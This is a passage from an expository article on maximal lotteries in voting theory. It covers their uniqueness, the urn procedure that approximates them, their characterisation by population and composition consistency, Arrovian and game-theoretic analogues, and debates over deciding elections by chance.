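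Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that this cannot happen if the number of voters is odd and each of them ranks all the candidates without ties. The reason is that every margin between two different candidates, counted in votes, is then odd.

Let S be the set of k candidates who have positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. If p and q are both maximal, then p′Mq and q′Mp are both at least 0, and since each is the negative of the other, both are 0. Every maximal lottery therefore has an expected margin of zero over each member of S. Its probabilities solve k linear equations in k unknowns, whose coefficients are the margins between members of S.

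The determinant of these equations is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of one term for each way of rearranging k objects so that none stays in its place. Each term is a product of odd numbers and is therefore odd. If k is even, the number of such rearrangements is odd (1 for two objects, 9 for four), so the determinant is odd and cannot be zero. The only solution would then give every candidate probability zero, which is not a lottery, so k must be odd. Deleting one candidate leaves an even number, and by the same argument the determinant of the smaller system is not zero. This fixes the ratios between all the probabilities, and since they must add up to 1, there is only one lottery.

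The argument also shows that, under these conditions, the support always contains an odd number of candidates.

Brandl and Brandt conclude that if several lotteries are maximal, adding one voter with any ranking leaves exactly one maximal lottery. In the six-voter election, a seventh voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C makes A the Condorcet winner. If the seventh voter ranks them C, A, B instead, there is a cycle with margins of 3, 3 and 1, and the maximal lottery gives A and C probability 3/7 each and B 1/7. Plurality and Borda's rule do not guarantee this. For example, when two candidates tie for first place under plurality, a new voter whose favourite is far behind does not break the tie.

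How often the problem arises depends on the size of the electorate. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (2010), Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters. They placed everyone at random on a sphere and had the voters rank the candidates by distance. The maximal lottery was unique in 77.1% of the elections. Exact ties between pairs of candidates were fairly common because the number of voters was even and not large, but such ties become rare with many more voters. When the lottery is not unique, Rivest and Shen propose choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which is the most evenly spread. In the six-voter election, this rule gives A a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3.

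### Margins, or only who wins

Suppose the gamblers ask the whole electorate, instead of one random voter, to choose between their two names. The payoffs are then +1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, whatever the margin. Game theorists call this the tournament game. In the five-voter example, it is the same as rock-paper-scissors, so its equilibrium gives each candidate a probability of 1/3 rather than 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

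Fishburn's 1984 definition covers both versions. He allowed any function of the margins that changes sign when the margin does. Cubing the margins, for example, would turn 1, 3 and 1 into 1, 27 and 1 and raise A's probability to 27/29. "Maximal lottery" on its own now usually means the version that uses the unmodified margins. Theorists call the equilibrium of the tournament game a C1-maximal lottery.

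When no two candidates tie, the equilibrium of the tournament game is unique, whatever the number of voters, because +1 and −1 are odd and the parity argument applies again. Its support is known as the bipartisan set. The support of the version with margins is the essential set; if there are several maximal lotteries, it contains every candidate to whom at least one of them gives positive probability. In a cycle of three the two sets are the same. With four candidates they can differ, as these five ballots show:

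| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, B, D, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |
| 5 | D, C, A, B |

In an election with four candidates, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one vote. D loses to B and to C by one vote but beats A by three. If only wins count, the lottery gives A, B and C 1/3 each and leaves out D, who loses to two of them. These three candidates form the bipartisan set. If margins count, D beats that lottery on average because of the large win over A. The maximal lottery then gives 1/5 to A, 3/5 to B, 0 to C and 1/5 to D, so the essential set is A, B and D.

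Both sets tend to be small. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (Laslier and Laslier, 2013) cites a result that the bipartisan set contains about half the candidates in tournaments where a coin toss settles every pair. Voters' preferences are more ordered than coin tosses, and Brandl and colleagues report that maximal lotteries had an average support of fewer than four candidates in simulations with several models of those preferences and up to 30 candidates.

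The lottery is sensitive to small changes in opinion because it uses the margins. Suppose shares α, β and γ of a large electorate hold the three rankings from the five-voter example, in the order of the table, and each share is below one half. The rule for cycles gives A the probability 1 − 2γ, B 1 − 2α and C 1 − 2β. A's probability therefore falls by two percentage points for every point that the third bloc gains. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out more generally that a slightly different mix of voters can change the lottery even when no majority changes direction.

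In the tournament game, the probabilities stay at 1/3 each as long as the cycle lasts, whether the majorities are at 51% or 70%. When a majority reverses, however, they jump further than in the version with margins. Suppose the third bloc grows from 49% to 51% while the other two remain equal. C becomes the Condorcet winner, and C's probability rises from 1/3 to 1 in the tournament game and from 0.49 to 1 in the version with margins. Both versions jump, but only the probabilities in the version with margins reflect that C was close to winning outright.

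### A rule with many discoverers

Germain Kreweras was thinking of the tournament game when he made his 1965 remark, which appeared in the proceedings of two summer seminars on mathematics and the social sciences. Fishburn named maximal lotteries in 1984 in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, where he proved that they exist and worked out many of their properties.

Several groups then arrived at the tournament game independently. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover reached it in 1992 while asking whether Condorcet's ideas should now be put into practice. In 1993, the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton used it to study competition between two parties, which gave the "bipartisan set" its name. Each party chooses a platform, and the one whose platform a majority prefers wins the election, so an equilibrium specifies how the parties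 should mix their platforms. In 1995, the mathematicians David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan studied the same game as a problem about directed graphs in which every pair of points is joined by an arrow from winner to loser.

In 2010, the computer scientists Rivest and Shen proposed comparing two voting systems by letting both choose a winner from the same ballots and counting how many voters prefer each result. No system can do better on average by this measure than one that draws the winner from a maximal lottery. They called this system the GT method, for game theory. They knew of Fishburn's work and thought it had received too little attention.

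In 2015 Miroslav Dudík, Katja Hofmann, Robert Schapire, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Masrour Zoghi introduced the "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They studied a machine learning problem in which a program repeatedly offers a user two options, such as two rankings of search results, and must find out what to offer by learning only which one the user prefers. If no option beats all the others, the natural target is a mix that wins at least half its comparisons against any option, which is a maximal lottery. Researchers who assign people to houses or partners call maximal lotteries "popular mixed matchings".

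Brandt (2017) describes these repeated discoveries in *Rolling the Dice*. A later overview, *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (2022), suggests that they happened because many disciplines face the problem of choosing among alternatives that they can compare only in pairs, where the comparisons may form cycles and may be random. The definition of a maximal lottery does not require the numbers in the matrix to come from voters.

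### An urn that approaches the lottery

The linear program needs someone to collect all the ballots and run the computation, and voters have to trust that person. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt describe a procedure that needs neither a computer nor a central authority. The group keeps an urn full of balls, each labelled with a candidate. The starting mix does not matter. A round goes as follows:

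1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls.
2. The voter says which of the two candidates is better, and that candidate is the group's decision for this round.
3. The voter relabels the other ball with the winner's name and returns both balls to the urn. If the labels were the same to begin with, nothing changes.
4. Once in a while, with a small probability r, the group skips these steps, draws a single ball and relabels it with a candidate picked at random. Brandl and Brandt call r the mutation rate.

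The procedure suits decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. Voters may join, leave or change their minds at any time, and nobody has to write down a full ranking. A voter who cares only about the current round has an incentive to answer honestly, but one who thinks further ahead could try to influence the urn.

The urn's average behaviour without mutations shows why it approaches the lottery. If p is the mix of labels in the urn, the number of balls for candidate x changes in each round by an average of 2p_x times x's expected margin over p. Labels that do well against the current contents of the urn therefore spread, and the others decline. Suppose the urn in the five-voter example starts with equal numbers of A, B and C. At first, B gains because it beats C by a large margin, C declines, and A stays level. Having more Bs and fewer Cs in the urn favours A, which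 then begins to spread. When the mix is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, every expected margin is zero, so the expected change in the number of balls for each candidate is also zero.

Without mutations, this drift does not lead to the maximal lottery. In an idealised urn with infinitely many balls, the mix can circle around the lottery for ever without getting closer. In a finite urn, chance eventually eliminates every label but one, and a lost label cannot come back. Mutations solve both problems by reintroducing lost labels and making the mix spiral inward.

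Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn can come as close as one likes to a maximal lottery for as large a share of the time as one likes. One first chooses a small enough mutation rate, because mutations pull the mix slightly towards equal shares, and then an urn large enough for that rate. If both conditions hold, then with probability 1 the urn is close to a maximal lottery in at least the required share of rounds in the long run. The chance of falling short of that share shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If the mutation rate is too small for the size of the urn, a single label fills the urn most of the time.

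Convergence here means that the average contents of the urn over time, and the frequencies with which the candidates have won the rounds, both end up close to a maximal lottery. The contents themselves keep fluctuating and occasionally drift away from it.

A Condorcet winner's name is soon on most of the balls in the urn. In the earlier example, 900 voters prefer A to each rival by two to one. When Brandl and Brandt simulated this election with 50 balls and a mutation rate of 2%, at least 45 balls named A in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By round 177, only 160 voters had answered a question. With nine million voters and the same margins, the run could have gone the same way, and the process would have consulted only a tiny fraction of them. For this election, an urn of 70 balls and a mutation rate of 1/60 are enough to ensure that, in the long run, at least 90% of the balls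 name A in at least 90% of the rounds.

Cycles take far longer. Another example has these 900 ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 375 | A, B, C, D |
| 300 | C, A, B, D |
| 225 | D, B, C, A |

D loses to every other candidate. A beats B by 450 votes, B beats C by 300 and C beats A by 150, so the rule for cycles gives A 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2. Brandl and Brandt used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds to show the urn approaching these probabilities. They acknowledge that a short run may choose poor candidates a considerable part of the time, including some whom every voter likes less than one particular rival.

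Small changes to the procedure produce other rules. If the whole electorate votes on each pair of balls, the urn approaches the equilibrium of the tournament game. If the urn holds equal numbers of each candidate's balls and nobody relabels them, the candidates win rounds in proportion to their Borda scores. Relabelling separates the maximal lottery from Borda's rule because it makes candidates compete against the current favourites rather than equally against the whole field.

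Laslier and Laslier had earlier studied an urn in which the number of balls grows. Each step draws two balls at random, returns both, and adds a new ball labelled with whichever of the two candidates the majority prefers. The share of labels outside the bipartisan set becomes negligible, but unless one candidate beats all the others, the shares of the remaining labels may keep cycling. In a cycle of three candidates, for example, the product of the three shares stays constant if one ignores random fluctuations, but it would have to rise for unequal shares to become equal.

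Drawing three balls solves the problem. The first two compete, and the winner faces the third. The product of the shares now rises until each share is 1/3. Laslier and Laslier prove that in any tournament without ties, the mix converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium of the tournament game. Unlike the urn with mutations, this one settles down, but slowly, because each new ball changes the mix less than the one before.

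Ecologists have studied almost the same process. In a model by Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine (2011), a fixed number of individuals belong to different species. Two individuals meet at random, and a member of the stronger species replaces the weaker individual. Which species is stronger depends on their rankings on several limiting factors in the environment, much as a majority depends on voters' rankings. In simulations with 25,000 individuals, the numbers of each species oscillated around the equilibrium of the corresponding game, so species in a cycle of dominance coexisted.

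That coexistence is temporary, because the model has no mutations and every species but one eventually dies out. In 2017, Jacopo Grilli and colleagues used the three-ball idea in a model where the winner among three random individuals replaces each one that dies. In an infinite population, the species' shares then converge to the equilibrium. In a finite population, extinction remains certain, but they argue that it takes longer than when individuals compete in pairs.

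## Why can clones not move a maximal lottery, and does any other rule do as well?

Maximal lotteries and ranked pairs both withstand clones because all members of a clone set have the same margin against any given outsider. Unlike ranked pairs, maximal lotteries also have the property that if two electorates reach the same result separately, they reach it when they vote together. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that, under a few background assumptions, no other rule combines this property with composition consistency, the stronger form of independence of clones.

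### The proof for clones

If we list the outsiders first and the clones after them, the majority margin matrix divides into four blocks:

| | Outsiders | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | margins between outsiders | the same column for every clone |
| Clones | the same row for every clone | margins between clones |

Composition consistency requires a two-stage count to give the same result as an ordinary one. In the first stage, a single stand-in b replaces the clone set. Let p be a maximal lottery over the outsiders and b, and let q be a maximal lottery over the clones alone. The combined lottery gives each outsider x the probability p_x and each clone c the probability p_b q_c. To show that it is maximal in the full election, we only need to check its expected margin against each single candidate:

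- Against an outsider y, every clone has the margin m(b, y), and the clones' probabilities add up to p_b. The combined lottery therefore does exactly as well against y as p does in the first stage, where p is maximal.
- Against a clone c, the outsiders contribute p's expected margin over b, and the clones contribute p_b times q's expected margin over c. Neither number can be negative, because p and q are both maximal.

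Conversely, every maximal lottery of the full election comes from a two-stage count, even when there are several. Take one that gives the clones some probability, and let q be the clones' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The full lottery has an expected margin of zero over every candidate in its support, and so also over q. The clones contribute nothing to this margin, since q has an expected margin of zero against itself, so the outsiders' contribution must also be zero. It is also zero against each single clone, because the outsiders have the same margins against all of them. The clones' contribution against any clone therefore cannot be negative, which makes q maximal among the clones. The first-stage lottery is maximal for similar reasons.

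The five-voter election from the previous section gave A a probability of 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each. Now let three versions of A run instead, with voters who disagree about which is best:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A₁, A₂, A₃, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A₂, A₃, A₁ |
| 1 | C, A₃, A₁, A₂, B |

The margins, in votes, are:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
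| A₂ | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| A₃ | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The three clones form a cycle with margins of 1, 3 and 1, so the lottery among them is 3/5 for A₁ and 1/5 each for A₂ and A₃. Multiplying by A's old probability of 3/5 gives 9/25, 3/25 and 3/25, and B and C keep 5/25 each. The lottery's expected margin against A₂, for example, is (9 × 1 − 3 × 3 − 5 × 1 + 5 × 1)/25 = 0. Even if A's supporters nominated a hundred versions of A, B and C would still have a probability of 1/5 each, as long as every voter ranked those versions side by side.

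### Agreement between two electorates

Suppose that two committees vote on the same candidates and that the rule chooses the lottery p for each of them. Population consistency requires that it also chooses p for the two committees combined. For maximal lotteries the proof takes two lines. If the first committee has a share λ of all the voters, and the committees' margin matrices are M₁ and M₂, the margins of the combined electorate are λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. For every lottery q,

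p′(λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂)q = λ p′M₁q + (1 − λ) p′M₂q ≥ 0.

This works because the margins enter the calculation unchanged. In the tournament game, where only the direction of each majority counts, the same argument fails. Take two committees of five:

| Voters | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 1 | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | B, A, C |

Each committee has a majority cycle, so the tournament game gives every candidate a probability of 1/3 in both. But among all ten voters, A beats B and C by 6 votes to 4 each and wins with certainty. Maximal lotteries avoid this contradiction because the two committees get different lotteries. The first gives C a probability of 3/5, the second gives B 3/5, and the other candidates get 1/5 each.

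Population consistency allows the combined electorate to have additional maximal lotteries. If three voters form Condorcet's cycle and three others hold the reverse rankings, each group has only one maximal lottery, which gives each candidate probability 1/3. When the groups are combined, their margins cancel and every lottery is maximal. Maximal lotteries therefore violate a stricter version of the axiom that forbids such additions, but only when the combined electorate has more than one maximal lottery.

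### Why a rule without lotteries cannot have both properties

The two requirements come from opposite sides of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Rules that award points for places on the ballot satisfy population consistency, because the points from two electorates add up. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule without lotteries can both satisfy it and always elect the Condorcet winner. Composition consistency holds for several rules in Condorcet's tradition, but Laslier showed in 1996 that it fails for a broad class of rules based on places.

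Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that the conflict is general. In their framework, no rule that only names winners, with or without ties, satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Their proof needs only three candidates and six electorates, each divided equally between the rankings shown:

| Electorate | Rankings | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC, BCA, CAB | A, B, C |
| 2 | ABC, CBA | A, B, C |
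| 3 | BCA, ACB | A, B, C |
| 4 | CAB, BAC | A, B, C |
| 5 | ABC, BCA | A, B |
| 6 | ACB, BAC | A, B |

Electorate 1 is Condorcet's cycle, where a rule that favours no candidate must produce a three-way tie. In electorate 2, A and B are clones. The pair ties with C, and A ties with B, so a composition-consistent rule again elects all three. The same reasoning applies to electorates 3 and 4. In electorate 5, B and C are clones and every voter prefers B to C, so A ties with B alone. In electorate 6, A and C are clones and every voter prefers A to C, so A and B tie again.

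A and B are therefore among the winners in all six electorates and, by population consistency, in every mixture of the six. These mixtures fill a solid region of the space of possible electorates, so A and B stay tied even after any small enough change in the votes. The framework rules this out by requiring exact ties to be exceptional.

Lotteries remove the conflict because they describe the outcomes more precisely. In electorate 1, the only maximal lottery gives each candidate 1/3, whereas in electorate 5 the maximal lotteries are the mixtures of A and B. No lottery is maximal in both, so population consistency places no constraint on the result of combining them. Without lotteries, the impossibility remains even if independence of clones replaces composition consistency.

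### Why only maximal lotteries are left

The main theorem of Brandl, Brandt and Seedig states that a probabilistic rule satisfies population consistency and composition consistency if and only if it chooses exactly the maximal lotteries. A rule here takes the share of voters who hold each ranking and returns one or more lotteries. It must also meet four background conditions:

- Unanimity: if all voters prefer one of two candidates, the rule elects that candidate.
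- Continuity: if a series of electorates approaches a limit, and the lotteries chosen for them also approach a limit, the rule chooses the limiting lottery for the limiting electorate.
- Convexity: if the rule chooses two lotteries, it also chooses every mixture of them.
- Decisiveness: arbitrarily close to every electorate there is another for which the rule chooses only one lottery.

The proof begins with two candidates. Suppose a rule elects a candidate with probability λ when 60% of voters prefer that candidate to the only rival. Now consider 60 voters who rank three candidates A, B, C and 40 who rank them C, B, A. A and B are clones, and so are B and C. If we group A with B, the pair beats C with probability λ, and A wins within the pair with probability λ, so A wins the election with probability λ². If we group B with C, A wins with probability λ. The two results agree only if λ is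 0 or 1. This excludes random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and elects its first choice, because A's probability would be 0.36 under the first grouping and 0.6 under the second.

Population consistency and decisiveness then imply that the rule is ordinary majority rule when there are two candidates. When voters are evenly divided, the rule must choose every lottery, including the one that elects A for certain. It also chooses that lottery when voters unanimously prefer A. Any majority for A is a mixture of these two electorates, so by population consistency the rule must choose that lottery in this case too. If it also allowed another lottery, it would do so for every smaller majority, which would violate decisiveness.

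For more candidates, the proof first shows that the rule can elect any Condorcet winner when the voters are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings. Now suppose that the rule somewhere chooses a lottery p that is not maximal. Some candidate x then has a positive expected margin over p. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig derive a contradiction as follows:

1. They replace each candidate with a number of clones proportional to its probability under p. Probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, for example, call for three clones, one and one. Composition consistency now makes the rule choose the lottery that gives all of these candidates the same probability.
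2. They relabel the candidates other than x in every possible way and combine the resulting electorates. Relabelling does not affect an equal lottery, so population consistency preserves it. The candidate x now beats each of the others in this lottery by the same margin.
3. They add many voters with evenly spread rankings, and a few who make x beat any candidates with zero probability. The equal lottery survives, and x is a Condorcet winner by a small margin.
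4. The rule must now allow both the certain election of x and the equal lottery. By constructing enough other electorates with the same equal lottery, they show that this happens throughout a solid region, which decisiveness forbids.

The rule can therefore choose only maximal lotteries, and it must choose all of them. If there is only one, the rule must choose it. If there are several, each corner of the set is the limit of maximal lotteries from nearby electorates that have only one. Continuity therefore forces the rule to include the corners, and convexity forces it to include everything between them.

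### What each requirement excludes

Three other rules show what the theorem would permit if one of its requirements were missing:

| Rule | Population consistency | Composition consistency | Independence of clones | Elects Condorcet winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda's rule | yes | no | no | no |
| Random dictatorship | yes | no | yes | no |
| Equilibrium with cubed margins | no | yes | yes | yes |

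Borda's rule fails because it allows teaming, as in the earlier example where B's supporters won by nominating a B′ ranked just below B. Under random dictatorship, clones don't change the other candidates' chances, because the ballots with a clone in first place are the same ones that had the original there. But the clones' share of the probability is split among them by first places alone, regardless of how the voters would choose among the clones if no one else were running.

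The proof for clones still works if the margins are cubed, because clones still have identical rows against outsiders, but population consistency fails. Suppose that in each of two equally large committees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by one vote each. In the first committee, a fourth candidate D loses to A by 5 votes and beats B and C by 3. In the second, D loses to B by 5 and beats A and C by 3. The lottery with 1/3 each for A, B and C has a positive expected cubed margin over D in both committees, because 125 − 27 − 27 = 71, so it is an equilibrium in both. In the combined electorate, D loses to A and B by 2 votes and beats C by 6. The cubes add up to 8 + 8 − 216 = −200, so the lottery is no longer an equilibrium.

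In a second version of the theorem, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies population consistency, independence of clones and the requirement to elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This version drops the assumption that clones should share their probability as they would in an election of their own. But it adds the assumption that a majority of 51% should win outright, which a supporter of random dictatorship disputes. The original version derives this conclusion from its two consistency requirements.

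Decisiveness matters most among the background conditions. Without it, a rule could allow every lottery over the candidates for whom there is no alternative that every voter prefers, and so leave most elections undecided. Continuity matters less. Without it, a rule could leave out the boundary of the set of maximal lotteries, but this makes a difference only when there are several. Unanimity excludes the rule that reverses every ballot before computing the lottery. Whether the theorem needs convexity is an open question.

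The theorem also requires at least four possible candidates, because with three the cubed-margin rule also satisfies population consistency. The proof itself assumes an unlimited supply of candidates because it keeps adding clones. Equal treatment of candidates follows from composition consistency, so the theorem does not assume it separately. If every candidate gets a clone and the originals then withdraw, each clone must receive its original's probability, so a candidate's name cannot affect the result.

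In practice, a group may only come close to a maximal lottery, as with the urn in the previous section. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* points out that any deviation from maximal lotteries violates at least one of the axioms. But because the set of maximal lotteries depends continuously on the votes, a rule that stays near it satisfies the axioms approximately. For example, it gives a Condorcet winner a probability close to 1.

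### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* derives the same rule from Arrow's conditions. It requires a social preference between any two lotteries, not only between candidates. If at least one voter prefers lottery p to lottery q and no voter prefers q to p, society must prefer p. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that society's preferences among the lotteries over a set of candidates depend only on the voters' preferences among those lotteries.

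Voters therefore need preferences over lotteries as well. Brandl and Brandt proved that, with four or more candidates and equal treatment of voters, Arrow's conditions are compatible only if each voter prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the better candidate when one candidate is drawn independently from each lottery. With five or more candidates, society must add up these comparisons, so it prefers a lottery p to a lottery q exactly when p has a positive expected majority margin over q. The maximal lotteries are those to which society prefers no other lottery.

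Their main example treats a lottery as a division of money. A hundred delegates vote on four proposals for dividing a budget between education, transport, health and the military:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Averaging the proposals' percentages for the four departments with these weights gives education 25%, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%. If D's delegates withdraw their proposal, the result stays the same. More generally, a lottery that is best in some set remains best in any smaller set that still contains it.

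"Ranking" is a loose word for these social preferences, because they can form cycles, although every closed set that contains all mixtures of its members has a best element. Even a single voter's preferences over lotteries can form a cycle. Take someone who ranks A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

- p elects C for certain.
- q elects A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- r elects B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

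This voter prefers p to q, since C beats D three fifths of the time and loses to A two fifths of the time. The voter also prefers q to r, because q produces the better candidate with probability 10/25 and r with probability 9/25, and otherwise they tie. But the voter prefers r to p, by 3/5 to 2/5, which completes a cycle.

The restriction on voters' preferences is harder to accept. A voter who ranks A over B over C must be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, even if the voter likes B almost as much as A. Economists usually let people attach a utility to each candidate and choose the lottery with the higher expected utility, which takes into account how much they prefer one candidate to another. If both voters and society have preferences of this kind, the theorem's conditions can be met only when each voter divides the candidates into two classes, good and bad, and the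 resulting rule is approval voting. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments, including a 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna, in which people do compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result. In the budget example, the restriction also rules out diminishing returns to spending on any one department.

Their version of independence is also limited to certain sets of lotteries, such as the set of all lotteries over A, B and C. If it applied to every convex set, no rule could satisfy the conditions. Arrow suggested in 1951 that admitting probability distributions as alternatives might resolve his paradox, although he could not foresee what form the solution would take.

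### Clones as an axiom for games

The definition of a maximal lottery relies on the idea of an equilibrium, and indifference to clones can help to justify that idea too. A Nash equilibrium is the same kind of equilibrium as in rock-paper-scissors, but for any number of players and any payoffs. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, considered rules that assign at least one combination of strategies to every finite game, and proved that Nash equilibrium is the only such rule with these properties:

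- Consequentialism: a player may divide probability between cloned actions in any way, and adding or deleting a clone changes nothing else.
- Consistency: if the rule selects the same strategies in two games, it also selects them when a coin toss decides which game the players are in and they must choose before the toss.
- Rationality: an action that does strictly better than all of a player's other actions, whatever the opponents do, has positive probability.

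Consistency in games corresponds to population consistency in voting, but involves averaging two games instead of combining two electorates. Clones are defined more strictly in games, where two actions are clones only if switching between them never changes any player's payoff. In the game of majority margins, A₁ and A₂ from the example above are not clones, because they do equally well against B and C but not against each other. The theorem about games therefore doesn't replace the theorem about voting.

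Rock-paper-scissors shows how the proof works. Suppose a rule lets both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Each player gets a clone of rock, so that four actions have probability 1/4 each, and the row player also gets a clone of paper that is never used. Consequentialism allows both changes. Averaging the game over every relabelling of each player's four equally likely actions preserves the strategies, by consistency, and makes each player's four actions clones of one another. Deleting the duplicates leaves a single action that stands for the whole mix.

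The row player now has two actions, the mix and the unused paper. Against the opponent's mix, the mix earns 0 on average, while paper earns 1/4, because paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. Paper is therefore strictly better but has probability zero, which violates rationality. The general proof follows the same plan but uses approximations when the probabilities are not fractions of whole numbers. As in the voting theorem, clones make unequal probabilities equal, and averaging then removes the differences between the actions.

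The theorem implies that players maximise their expected payoff, although this is not one of the axioms. Expected payoffs enter through consistency, which treats a coin toss between two games as a single game with the average payoffs. The proof also shows that the rule must select every Nash equilibrium, so any refinement that singles out some equilibria in every game as more plausible violates consequentialism or consistency. The main result is also robust in one direction. If payoffs are on a fixed scale and the names of actions do not matter, a rule that nearly satisfies the axioms selects only approximate equilibria.

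Without consequentialism, other rules qualify. One lets each player choose any best reply to opponents who pick all their actions with equal probability. In the game of majority margins, these best replies are the Borda winners, and cloning a candidate can change them because the opponent then picks that kind of candidate more often. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) gives another example, logit quantal response equilibrium, which models players who choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. In this model, a player with two equally good actions uses each half the time. If one is cloned, the player uses each of the three with probability 1/3, so the total probability of the cloned action and its copy rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

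Nash equilibrium can also be derived from axioms other than indifference to clones. In *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, Crescenzi (2025) uses two axioms about dominant and dominated strategies and two about how solutions should behave when games contract or expand.

The clone axiom is also harder to formulate when players can coordinate. Suppose a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and one player's action has a clone. The mediator could recommend the original whenever the opponent is told to go left, and the clone whenever the opponent is told to go right. The two actions have the same payoffs, but the player can tell from the recommendation what the opponent will do, and may want to ignore the recommendation. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) shows that the three earlier axioms no longer single out Nash equilibrium in this setting,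 and that the result depends on which divisions between clones the clone axiom permits.

If the axiom permits only divisions in a fixed ratio, which carry no information, suitable versions of the other axioms lead to correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow the recommendation after hearing it. If it permits every division, a weaker rationality axiom leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player does at least as well by agreeing in advance to follow the recommendation as by committing to any fixed action. Brandl also proves that the axiom permitting every division is incompatible with the stronger requirement that the mediator never recommends a dominated action.

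## What does the rule give up in return?

Maximal lotteries are the only rule that combines population consistency with composition consistency, so anyone who wants both must also accept the rule's drawbacks. The winner may be chosen by lottery, extra support can lower a candidate's chances, some voters can gain by lying about their preferences, and between two candidates, one preferred by 51% of voters wins with certainty.

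### How often does the rule draw lots?

Exact ties aside, the rule draws lots only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be uncommon in real elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, by Brandl and colleagues, cites a summary of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 in which William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

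Cycles become more likely as the number of candidates grows. Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig simulated elections with 15 voters in a spatial model that political scientists often use. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of the elections with three candidates and in 59% of those with fifty. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among seven candidates is at least 63%, but critics argue that this assumption makes cycles look much more common than they are.

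Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (2018), simulated 100,000 elections for each of nine combinations of candidates and voters. They treated every possible tally as equally likely, where a tally records how many voters hold each ranking. The share of elections with a Condorcet winner was:

| Candidates | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
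|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

With 21 candidates and 501 voters, the lottery gave a positive probability to 2.87 candidates on average, and to five or more in 21.3% of elections. In elections without a Condorcet winner, the average was about 3.7. The tournament game, which ignores the size of each majority, had a higher overall average of 3.18. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker regard all these figures as upper bounds because their model produces more cycles than real elections do. Random dictatorship, by contrast, gives a chance to every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first, so it draws lots in almost every election.

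### Should chance decide at all?

The economist Roger Myerson, following the political scientist William Riker, objected that a random outcome depends on something unrelated to the voters' preferences and so cannot purely express their will. Rivest and Shen replied that Myerson and Riker "have it backwards", because for any rule without lotteries there is another rule whose winners the voters prefer on average, while no rule has this advantage over a maximal lottery. They also noted that officials already use chance to break ties. In 2009, two candidates for the council of Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards for the seat, and a coin toss decided who became mayor of Wendell, Idaho.

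This reply concerns averages, so it may not comfort someone who loses a draw. But when majority preferences form a cycle, a rule without lotteries also elects a candidate whom a majority would replace with a particular rival. It chooses which majority to overrule by a fixed convention instead of a draw.

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who arrived at the tournament game in 1992, thought that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but they doubted whether society would accept so much reliance on chance in public decisions. They wanted reformers to consult public opinion first, and perhaps to educate the public. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig expect that electing a US president this way would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. They consider the rule better suited to frequent group decisions, such as which song an internet radio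 station plays next. Risk-averse voters have less to fear there, because luck evens out over many draws.

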